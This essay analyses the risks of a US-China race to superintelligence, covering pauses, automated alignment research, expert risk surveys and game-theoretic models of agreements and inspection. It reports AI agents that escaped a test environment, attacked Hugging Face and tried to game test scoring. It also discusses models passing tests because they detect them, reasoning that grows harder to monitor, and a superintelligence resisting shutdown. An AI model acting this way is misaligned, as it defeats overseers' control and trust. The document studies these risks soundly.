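Each month of delay uses up more of the lead, so the decision gets harder as a pause goes on. The managers also have to think about blame, because everyone will know who made the mistake if they pause and China wins, but nobody will be able to prove that a pause prevented a disaster.

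Promising in advance to devote resources to alignment is easy, but such promises can fail, as the history of Aschenbrenner's old team shows. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to the Superalignment team, then disbanded the team in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a Fortune report that OpenAI never kept the commitment. A government that believed its survival was at stake would be under more pressure than a company with commercial rivals to use that computing power for something else.

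### The proponents' reply

Supporters of a national project can answer that winning means having a superintelligence that obeys its owners. A president who understood this would see that building a misaligned one means losing badly, so he would not need a special rule to make him careful. He would also have secret intelligence about China and control over every American competitor, which no company has. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos suggests that people who take the danger seriously sometimes accept losses to avoid it.

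This is a fair reply if the president believes the danger is large. Anthropic's leaders founded the company because they worried about the danger, but an elected government might not share their worry, and Trump has rejected a slowdown. A project would also have many managers who had spent years being rewarded for speed. The proponents' argument shows that an informed and cautious government could use a lead well, but it leaves open whether the United States would have such a government when it mattered.

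Rules made in advance could make the outcome depend less on who was in charge. Congress could reserve a fixed share of the project's computers for alignment, so that managers couldn't quietly use them for other work. It could also require a permit for each large training run, which would put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue. The official who issued the permits should work outside the project and should not lose their job if China built superintelligence first.

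A rule could also settle how much lead is enough before anyone has to decide under pressure. For instance, the law might require the project to spend one month on safety for every three months of lead before starting its next large training run. An independent body such as CAISI would estimate the lead, using tests it had chosen beforehand. With an eight-month lead, the project would have to wait nearly three months, which is much less than Amodei wants but more than OpenAI's two pauses combined. But managers who wanted to avoid the delay would have an incentive to exaggerate how close China was.

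Any such rule could be removed or ignored. Anthropic wrote its own promise to pause and later removed it. A president could ask Congress to change the law, or claim emergency powers and ignore it, and in a secret project few people would find out. Still, overriding a law takes more effort than deciding not to pause, and it leaves a record of who did it. It would help most to change the project's orders so that they count losing control of an AI as a defeat and allow for finishing second. The project's managers could then stop without failing at their job.

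### Can a crash project finish alignment?

Time is useful only if researchers have enough of it to do the work. The Manhattan Project built a bomb in a few years partly because its scientists knew what they were trying to make. At the Trinity test in July 1945, they could see that it worked.

Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung argue in *Against the Manhattan Project framing of AI alignment* (2026), published in the journal Mind & Language, that alignment is a different kind of problem. (Dung also co-wrote two of the papers against racing.) They criticise the common idea that developers can first "solve" alignment and then build only aligned systems. In their view this way of talking rests on five doubtful assumptions:

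1. An AI is either aligned or not, with nothing in between.
2. Alignment is a single property that exists in nature, like being magnetic, and not a label for several different things.
3. The problem is mainly one for scientists and engineers.
4. They can realistically expect to solve it.
5. They can define success clearly enough to measure it.

The third and fifth assumptions matter most for a project with a limited lead. Even if engineers build an AI that does exactly what its operators intend, the president and Congress could give it conflicting orders. Whom it should obey is a political question that more engineering can't settle, and a secret project would have little time or opportunity for public debate.

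The project's managers would have no test that could show alignment had succeeded, as the Trinity test showed that the atomic bomb worked. After six months of work, an AI might pass every test because it was aligned, or because it could tell when it was being tested. Without an agreed definition of success, people who wanted to resume training could say the work was good enough, and people who wanted more time couldn't prove them wrong. A fixed pause would then end on schedule, whether or not the problem had been solved.

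Aschenbrenner has a good answer to the first assumption. His plan requires only that the first automated researchers be trustworthy enough to help align their successors, and he never claimed that alignment was all or nothing. Engineers have similarly made airliners much safer without making them perfectly safe. But they learned a great deal from crashes, and a project might not be able to learn from a superintelligence that escaped.

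The best hope for finishing the alignment work quickly is that AI will do most of it. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and use it to align more powerful systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Google DeepMind also expects AI to improve human oversight and perhaps replace some of it. In August 2026 Anthropic published its own work on automated alignment researchers. If such systems can do reliable research, thousands of copies could work day and night, and a six-month pause would be worth far more than six months of human effort.

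How much more depends on the part of the work that AI can't speed up. Suppose a programme of alignment research would take people two years, and AI can do 80% of it ten times faster. That part would take about two months. The other 20%, such as checking the results and deciding what the AI ought to do, would still take nearly five months. The whole programme would take a little under seven months, which is about the length of the average American lead since 2023. If AI could do only half the work, the programme would take more than 13 months. (These numbers are illustrative too, and Amodei's request for a year or two may already allow for help from AI.)

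Automated researchers are likely to do best on problems where a computer can score the answer, because they can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work. But an agent rewarded for a high score may find a way to get one without solving the problem. People would have to check for this, and the more research the agents produced, the more checking there would be. The agents could also speed up capabilities research, so a project would gain time for alignment only if it kept most of them off that research.

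## Is misaligned AI the likeliest outcome of a race?

A project short of time might finish building superintelligence before it finishes its alignment work. Critics of racing agree that this could be catastrophic, but their claims about how likely it is vary widely in strength. Evidence for a modest claim is often treated as proof of a much bolder one.

### How strong a claim?

The most modest claim is that racing makes loss of control more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue only for this claim, though in one sentence they go further and call the probability "high". A critic of racing can defend the modest claim without knowing how large the risk is, by showing that a race leaves less time for safety work or makes developers less careful.

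Rendall and colleagues go further and think a race makes the risk too high to accept. They write that "none of these scenarios is a foregone conclusion", but that it would be foolish to ignore the danger even if fears of it are probably unfounded. Defending this position requires at least a rough estimate of the risk and a view about how bad the alternatives are.

People disagree about how bad the alternatives are as much as about the risk. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk destroying the atmosphere with the first atomic test. A government that cared only about its own survival would see no difference between human extinction and domination by a rival, since it would be gone either way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be substantially worse. To a president who thought it three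 times as bad, a 10% risk of extinction would outweigh a 20% risk of Chinese domination.

A bold claim is that misaligned AI is the single most likely result of a race. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make an even stronger claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Max Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes. Defending the first claim requires showing that developers will probably fail at alignment and that this failure is more likely than any other outcome.

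If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, even a slow and careful project would lose control of its superintelligence, so racing could hardly raise the risk further. It would only bring the disaster forward and leave less time to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Racing would raise the risk most if alignment is difficult but possible.

### From a decisive advantage to a loss of control

Most arguments that racing is dangerous, including the argument that a mandate to win leads to a misaligned AI, depend on developers cutting corners. Katzke and Futerman's argument from speed would apply even to careful developers. They infer that a decisive military advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability. Such a leap suggests an intelligence explosion and would leave developers little time to extend their control methods.

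Anyone who expects superintelligence to be decisive should also expect it to be harder to control. To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the chance of an intelligence explosion is 30%, and that superintelligence would be decisive 60% of the time after an explosion but only 10% of the time after slower progress. Someone who became certain that superintelligence would be decisive should then raise their estimate of an explosion from 30% to 72%. If developers lose control 40% of the time after an explosion and 10% of the time otherwise, the overall risk of losing control rises from 19% to about 32%, which is a large increase but still leaves developers more likely to keep control than to lose it.

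One objection is that a slow, steady lead could also become decisive. If American AI became 20% better than Chinese AI each year, by some measure of military usefulness, it would be about 15 times better after 15 years without any leap, and researchers would have had that time to adapt their control methods.

Katzke and Futerman answer this in a footnote. Rivals would see well in advance that they were losing, so they could spy on the leader or attack it before its advantage became decisive. Gradual advances also tend to spread across borders, and a country can stay competitive without being first.

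This is a good reply if the leader sells its AI around the world, as American companies do now. It is less convincing about Aschenbrenner's project, which would sell nothing and guard its research closely. Rivals might also see the danger but be unable to stop it, because destroying data centres could gain them only a few months and might start a nuclear war. If they did attack, the race would end in war rather than misaligned AI. That would still be bad for the racers, but it would not support the boldest claim.

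A sudden military leap could also happen without an intelligence explosion. For example, a new sensor that revealed every submarine could upset the nuclear balance while AI improved at an ordinary pace, though Fearon doubts that any such invention would be enough. The inference is therefore probabilistic, and its strength depends on how likely an intelligence explosion is.

### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

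In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a machine might not, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last, or the work could run short of something AI can't supply.

They ask when progress would speed up by itself, without more researchers or computers. Their model follows two quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how little computing power developers need to train a model of a given ability. It has improved about 700-fold since 2019 on one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model. Capability, C, measures how able the models are.

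Better algorithms affect the rate of further improvement in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable models, which help with the search. Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

(effect of A on new improvements) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on new improvements) > 1.

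As an invented example, suppose the first elasticity is 0.3, the second is 0.5 and the third is 1. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, so growth would gradually slow unless companies kept adding people and computers. If models became twice as useful to researchers, the third elasticity would rise to 2 and the total to 1.3, and growth would speed up even without those additions. In ordinary industries, from farming to semiconductors, the first elasticity alone is well below 1, which is why steady progress there has needed ever more research.

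Cunningham and colleagues then apply the model to Epoch AI's capabilities index. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, their rough estimate is that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise would multiply productivity by about 2.4, less than the factor of about 4 needed for progress to sustain itself.

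So there was probably no self-sustaining acceleration when they published in September 2026. But they say the 9% figure has been rising, and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. The calculation is crude because the companies haven't published the data needed to make it precise, such as how fast their algorithms improve and how many technical advances come from AI.

Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR estimated in November that AI had nearly doubled the company's pace, but even a lasting doubling would not prove that an explosion had begun. AI might double the speed of research once and then raise it no further, because people still have to choose the experiments or the experiments have to wait for computers. In the model, an explosion depends on whether each gain produces a further gain large enough to keep research accelerating.

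AI might also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that affect the wider world. An AI that excelled at making training runs cheaper would not necessarily be able to design a missile defence or outwit a general. In that case, progress inside the laboratories could be very fast without giving anyone a decisive advantage.

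Evidence against an intelligence explosion should reassure people who worry about loss of control, but it also weakens the case for racing. If progress stays gradual, researchers will have longer to adapt their control methods, and a country that comes second will have longer to catch up.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

Developers already struggle to keep much weaker systems within their instructions. The best-documented failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how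 the test was scored so that they could beat it.

This is misalignment in the ordinary sense, since the agents pursued a score in ways their developers had not intended. It also casts some doubt on plans to have AI systems supervise one another, because hundreds of agents cooperated in breaking the rules. But they seem to have been pursuing a better test result, not power over people, and OpenAI stopped them. The later incident that led OpenAI to pause training in September was smaller.

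OpenAI has also reported that its Astra model's reasoning is harder to monitor. Aschenbrenner's plan relies partly on reading AI models' reasoning, and he expected to lose this method only during an intelligence explosion. If it is already becoming less reliable, researchers may have to replace it sooner than he expected.

Developers nevertheless rate the risk from misalignment in their current models as low, while some of their own employees are very worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The ratings and the worry can both be right, because current models may be too weak to do irreparable harm even if they are misaligned, and Hubinger's estimate includes models built over the next ten years.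 The ratings are therefore weak evidence about the risk from a race to superintelligence. They also come from companies that would have to adopt costly safeguards if they rated the risk higher.

### What researchers estimate

Surveys are the nearest thing to a general expert opinion, although none of them asks about a government project with orders to win.

In the newest survey, a small one, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026 how plausible it was that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. Nearly half of the researchers also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. These answers are compatible, because a risk can be plausible without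 being likely. For the same reason, the survey doesn't show how probable the researchers thought a disaster was.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 272 experts' estimates, made in late 2025, of the chance that each of 24 risks would have catastrophic results by 2030. Assuming developers and governments carried on as usual, the experts put the chance above 10% for 18 of the risks. But the threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, since it included losses of more than $100 billion, which a very bad cyberattack might cause without any AI escaping control. The experts most often named weapons and cyberattacks among their three greatest concerns, followed by the centralisation of power, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

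A survey by the research group AI Impacts addresses the subject more directly. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 question, which asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. When AI Impacts asked about the same outcome a year later, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

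These figures cover every way AI might cause such an outcome, including a dictator using an obedient AI to seize permanent power. They also cover both futures in which countries race and futures in which they don't. A typical AI researcher seems to take the danger seriously but think it is much less likely than not.

Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less of their research. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is framed. Respondents thought machines would probably be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date was 2098 when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic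 about what the field can achieve.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard on the risks of AI, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question, and their average was 50.5%. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%, IDM reports, although they were not asked to include disempowerment.

Some people inside the companies give much higher numbers than the surveys. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Both gave their estimates in interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human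 extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). This is the estimate closest to the boldest claim about racing. It is one person's judgement, but it concerns roughly the situation that a race would create.

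### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics dispute several steps in the argument. Some doubt that AI will improve so fast. Klainerman, a mathematician, says that impressive recent results don't by themselves show that general intelligence is accelerating in a self-sustaining way. Others point out that even brilliant ideas must go through manufacturing and procurement before they have large effects. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates support these doubts for now, though less firmly than if the 9% figure were constant.

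Fearon doubts that superintelligence is a useful idea, and asks how anyone can define something we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People could hardly have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a real danger. This shows that we shouldn't dismiss the risk, but it doesn't show that disaster is the likeliest outcome. If we can't imagine superintelligence, confident predictions about what it would do are also suspect.

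Rendall and colleagues question the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it. They say that philosophers disagree about whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral views, and that an AI might recognise what was right and not care. An AI could also harm us without hating us. Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric project.

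Many people also assume that we could switch off an AI that misbehaved, and OpenAI did stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its goals were, and might copy itself elsewhere or persuade someone to leave it running. They think the only chance to stop it would be before it became superintelligent, when people might still fail to notice anything wrong.

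Some people also suspect that companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another of Palisade's interviewees, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. But commercial motives can't explain the AI Impacts results, since most of the respondents probably don't work at the leading companies. A better reason for caution is that in a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest concern. A person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation, but the 3% figure does suggest that the most alarmed researchers are a small minority.

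### Why present systems settle so little

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no decisive evidence about the risk of misalignment is possible, in either direction, until AI systems are much more capable, so the behavior of today's models can't settle the question. Most current alignment methods, such as human feedback, probably work only over a limited range of AI ability.

Good behaviour now is therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence would behave well, especially if the model knows that someone is testing it. Suppose a model is as likely to be aligned as misaligned. An aligned model passes a certain test 99% of the time, and a misaligned one recognises the test and passes 90% of the time. A pass should then raise our confidence that the model is aligned only from 50% to about 52%. (The numbers are invented, but the point holds whenever a misaligned model has a reason to pass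 and knows how.)

Bad behaviour now is also weak evidence of a later disaster because developers can study a model that cheats on tests and change how they train the next one. What they learn from a failure in July 2026 may prevent a much worse one in 2028. The incidents are evidence against the claims that alignment is already solved and that developers would never let a dangerous system act outside its limits. They are weaker evidence on whether alignment will fail when it matters most, because nobody knows whether alignment methods will improve as fast as the models.

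A long run of good behaviour could even be harmful if it made people complacent. Rendall and colleagues compare this with nuclear deterrence, which governments treat as permanently reliable because it has not failed so far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the first AGI might be aligned well enough not to cause a catastrophe, but a more powerful successor might not be.

### How else a race could end

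Misaligned AI could be a high risk without being the most likely outcome, because a race could end in several other ways. The United States or China might build a superintelligence and control it. War might stop the work, the governments might reach an agreement, or the technology might prove too hard to build.

Whether misaligned AI is the most likely outcome of a race depends partly on how the other outcomes are divided. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the race produces a superintelligence, and a 50% chance that its makers then lose control of it. Misaligned AI would have a probability of 30%. If a controlled American superintelligence had a probability of 20% and a controlled Chinese one 10%, misaligned AI would be more likely than either, but only as likely as the two together. It would be less likely than nobody building a superintelligence, which would have a probability of 40%.

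A clearer question is whether a country that finishes the race is more likely to lose control of its AI than to keep it. The typical answer in the AI Impacts survey is well below the 50% this would require. A respondent who gave a 10% chance of disaster might think that all the danger came from superintelligence, and that there was only a 40% chance of anyone building it. Their estimate of the risk once somebody built it would still be only 25%. A reckless race might push that above 50%, but it would have to more than triple the odds of losing control, from 1:3 to over 1:1. We can't tell from the models, the simulation games or the companies' conduct how large the effect of racing would be, so the claim that loss of control is the likeliest outcome remains a judgement about how hard alignment is.

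Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI might make catastrophic misuse more likely, since an AI that reliably obeys is more useful to a would-be dictator. So a race could become less likely to end in a misaligned AI without becoming much safer.

Opponents of racing don't need to show that misaligned AI is the most likely outcome. Under many official frameworks for managing risk, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would count as "intolerable", according to IDM. The typical researcher's estimate of the risk is about that high, though it has no time limit. Supporters of racing can reply that the risk may be just as high if China builds the AI instead.

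## Could rivals agree not to race?

If China is going to build superintelligence whatever the United States does, the dangers of a race aren't enough reason for an American president to stay out. The president would have to weigh the risk of an American AI that nobody controlled against the risk of a Chinese one, which might or might not obey Beijing. The case against racing is much stronger if the president can influence what China does.

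### Finishing a race and starting one

To explain why a government might race, Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to finish building a superintelligence. It sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds one and a 20% chance of a Chinese superintelligence, which would be equally bad, if it doesn't, so it goes ahead.

Haste could reverse this. If the project had skipped months of testing to stay ahead, its chance of losing control might be 25%, and the United States would do better to hold back even without an agreement. Anyone who uses the example to defend racing needs to show that the race hasn't pushed the first figure above the second.

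A country that is still deciding whether to race also has to consider that it might lose. Suppose the United States and China both race, one of them is certain to build a superintelligence, and the United States has a 75% chance of being first. The United States then has a 25% chance of disaster from a Chinese victory and a 7.5% chance from losing control of its own AI, or 32.5% in all. Holding back would be safer if China then had only a 20% chance of building a superintelligence, but far more dangerous if China was certain to build one. So the president needs to know how likely China is to race, and how much that depends on his decision.

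### The trust dilemma in numbers

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. To avoid this, they need some way to punish cheating. In a trust dilemma, each country races only because it fears that the other will, so they mainly need reassurance.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence creates a trust dilemma. Because a race could lead to war, an uncontrolled AI or a dictatorship at home, a country would rather not build a superintelligence even if nobody else was trying to. They illustrate this with a table of payoffs, in which "cooperate" means not building one and "defect" means racing:

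| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman say that a country should race if its rival does. Their table fits this if it lists the column player's payoff first, so that a lone racer gets 2 and the country that holds back gets 0. Tables like this usually list the row player's payoff first, but then the country that holds back would get 2 and the lone racer 0. Holding back would be best whatever the other country did, and there would be no dilemma.

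On that reading, we can work out how much trust an agreement needs. Let q be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10q to the United States, because it gets 10 if China also holds back and nothing if China races. Racing is worth 2q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if

10q > 1 + q, which simplifies to q > 1/9.

A president should hold back if he sees more than about an 11% chance that China will keep its word, even if he thinks it will probably cheat. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect.

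The low threshold depends on the payoff of 2 for a lone racer, which reflects their view that even an unopposed project would probably end badly. If the payoff were 8, the president would need to be more than one-third confident in China's restraint, and at 9.5, more than two-thirds confident. At 12, racing alone would be better than mutual restraint, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

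### The fear of being left behind

In the table, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0, only 1 less than if both had raced. That gap seems too small, since Katzke and Futerman assume a government regards being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome.

The effect is easier to see if each payoff is a country's chance of remaining free and in control of its own affairs. In an invented example, this chance is 100% if both countries hold back and 90% for a country that races alone. If both race, each is equally likely to win, but haste raises the winner's risk of losing control to 20%. Each country then has a 40% chance. A country that holds back while the other races has no chance. With these numbers, the president should hold back only if he is more than 80% confident that China will too.

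This example counts loss of control but leaves out war and dictatorship. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of avoiding each of the three dangers, or about 51% overall. In a two-way race, each country's chance is half that, or about 26%. The president then needs to be only a little more than one-third confident in China. People who fear only misaligned AI should therefore demand strong assurances from a rival, while those who accept all of Katzke and Futerman's warnings can settle for much weaker ones.

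A country with a lead needs more reassurance than its rival. If the United States had a 75% chance of winning the race in the 80% example, it would need to be about 86% confident in China, while China would need only 67% confidence in the United States. Aschenbrenner would have the United States build a lead before making China an offer. That could make China more willing to accept an agreement to stop, but it would also make the United States less willing to offer one.

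### Slowing down or not building

Researchers at RAND find it easier to see how the countries could be stuck in a race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. Exactly one country develops AGI first and gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B.

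If both countries choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. When either country accelerates, both also suffer a loss, c, which represents dangers such as misuse, war and an AI that nobody controls.

At a normal pace, each country expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. It therefore gains by accelerating if

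(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of being first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. If this product is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma. In that game, if both countries keep to a normal pace or both accelerate, neither gains by changing speed alone.

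For example, let first place be worth 100 and second place 40, and let the slower country have a 20% chance of being first. Accelerating alone is then worth an extra 0.3 × 60, or 18. If the danger costs 10, both countries will accelerate, but if it costs 25, they could agree not to. Now suppose the United States gives its project a mandate to win because it thinks second place would be worth −200. Accelerating alone would be worth an extra 90, so even if the danger cost 80, the United States would gain by breaking an agreement that China was keeping. It would still be better off if both countries kept the agreement than if both accelerated. (Abraham and colleagues assume that second place has some positive value, so this extends their example.)

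This game differs from Katzke and Futerman's mainly in that somebody always develops AGI. Restraint only means taking longer, and one country will come second even if both behave perfectly. In *The Manhattan Trap*, restraint means that nobody builds a superintelligence, so neither country has to live under the other's. That is closer to a ban, while restraint in this game is closer to an agreement to slow development. The two papers also concern different systems, since Katzke and Futerman exclude AGI from their argument.

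A ban can remove the temptation to race as well as the fear of losing. Suppose that never building a superintelligence is worth 0, winning is worth W and a disaster costs D. If the chance of disaster is p, a country that builds alone expects (1 − p)W − pD. It would rather leave superintelligence alone if

p > W/(W + D).

If a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the countries face a trust dilemma once the risk of disaster exceeds 10%. If the two are equally large, the risk has to exceed 50%. The harm from a Chinese victory doesn't appear in the formula, because China can't win if it isn't building superintelligence. Fear of a Chinese victory affects how much trust the United States needs, but it doesn't explain why the United States would want to break an agreement that China was keeping.

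Fear doesn't always justify joining a race either. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing to China is worth −1, and a disaster is still worth −9. If China races alone with a 10% risk of disaster, the United States has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9, or 1.8. If the United States joins, its equal chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving an expected loss of nine times the risk of disaster. It should therefore stay out if joining would push that risk above 20%. Abraham and colleagues assume in their game that a second hurried project adds nothing to the danger of the first, but they acknowledge that relaxing this assumption could change the countries' choices.

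### When both governments see the danger

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike to the model makes the rivalry worse. But when Root also adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI, the countries may have reason to cooperate to stop the technology from spreading.

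The analysts who call the race a prisoner's dilemma agree with Katzke and Futerman that a large enough shared danger can make an agreement possible. They differ on how large the danger must be compared with the benefit of winning.

For rivals to agree not to race, both governments have to see the danger as large. Suppose a risk of disaster above 10% makes building superintelligence unattractive, and the United States puts the risk at 20% while China puts it at 1%. China will want to build even if the United States holds back. An American president who knows this can't rely on China to hold back, however worried he is. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it, so their game leaves out this obstacle.

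An agreement could also become less stable if alignment research succeeds. Cutting the risk from 20% to 5%, for example, would make building a superintelligence attractive to both countries again. Katzke and Futerman expect that an agreement would need little enforcement because nobody would want to break it, but that is plausible only while the danger remains high or governments believe it does.

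A durable agreement would therefore need to settle what happens if building a superintelligence becomes fairly safe. Rendall and colleagues mention proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research, modelled on American plans from 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the final version of those plans, and Rendall and colleagues think the AI proposals would face some of the same obstacles.

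### The time a cheater needs

Countries may behave better if they can respond to cheating, so Abraham and colleagues also model countries that choose their speed repeatedly. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn money from ordinary AI.

This makes cooperation easier when AGI seems far away, because most of the countries' near-term gains come from ordinary AI. It also lets them agree that if either accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. In the example where accelerating alone is worth 18 and the danger subtracts 10, suppose ordinary AI is worth the same at either speed. A cheater gets the extra 18 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it faces the extra danger permanently. Cheating is worthwhile if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is more than 10/18, or about 56%.

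We can think of a round as the time it takes to notice cheating and react. Aschenbrenner rejected a treaty because a government that broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. If inspectors also took months to notice, his objection holds in the model. If they noticed within weeks, a cheater would probably lose its advantage before AGI arrived. An agreement made during an intelligence explosion would have much less time to work than one made earlier.

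However, repeated choices may not help. Root finds that they make the competition worse. In the game Abraham and colleagues describe, the threat of retaliation also does not deter a country that can cheat undetected.

### What inspectors would have to see

Arms races are expensive, yet countries sign few arms control treaties. Katzke and Futerman adopt an explanation from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promise, or nobody will trust the treaty. But what they see might also help a rival attack it, so if they see too much, the country may prefer an arms race despite the expense.

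For example, Chinese inspectors might visit an American data centre to check that nobody was training a superintelligence. If the same computers ran software for choosing military targets, the inspectors could learn something about American war plans. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training centres separate from computers that run military AI.

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, studied which technologies make this problem worse. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, and they learn more secrets when a country uses the technology throughout its economy and armed forces. AI in general has both disadvantages, so Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty covering all of it to fail.

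They are more hopeful about an agreement on superintelligence. No economy depends on it yet, and building it would probably require the largest data centres. Satellites can already photograph construction on that scale, so a country would reveal little by letting others confirm it.

But satellite images can't show whether the computers are training a superintelligence or the next commercial chatbot. Katzke and Futerman would apply controls to projects developing the most advanced general-purpose AI, which would include commercial ones. Businesses and armies already depend on earlier models of this kind. Even if a ban on superintelligence cost the economy nothing, checking compliance might mean inspecting or limiting the industry's most valuable work.

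Governments could combine several methods to check compliance. Employees could report secret projects, outside auditors could examine a company's records, and chips could have built-in features that report or restrict their use. None of these methods would be completely reliable, but governments wouldn't need any one of them to catch every violation.

Suppose the president thinks there is a 60% chance that China is keeping an agreement, and he needs to be 80% confident to keep holding back. If inspectors would catch a cheater 75% of the time and they find nothing, he should become about 86% confident, which is enough (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25) ≈ 0.86). If they would catch only a quarter of cheaters, finding nothing would raise his confidence to only about 67%.

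Katzke and Futerman add that each successful inspection would make later ones less important, because both governments would get used to restraint. But a government's early cooperation would be a poor guide to its later behavior if it was complying only until it had a better opportunity to cheat.

### How a project could become easier to hide

Katzke and Futerman's hopeful 2024 assessment covered only the methods of that time. If developers could train a superintelligence across many ordinary data centres, there might be no single huge site to photograph. Inspectors would have to monitor the connections between sites, or the activity in thousands of separate buildings.

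Better algorithms could have the same effect by reducing the number of chips a project needs. Training a model to the level of GPT-2 has become 700 times more efficient since 2019. With the same improvement, a project that would need 100,000 chips today would need about 140, which could fit in an unremarkable building. The improvement for a superintelligence might be much smaller, since researchers know far more about reproducing an old model than about building something new. Rendall and colleagues still expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

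A ban based on counting chips would therefore become less reliable over time, and counting more carefully wouldn't fix that. Governments might have to limit the research itself, which is much harder to observe. But an agreement that worked for only five years could give alignment researchers more than the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

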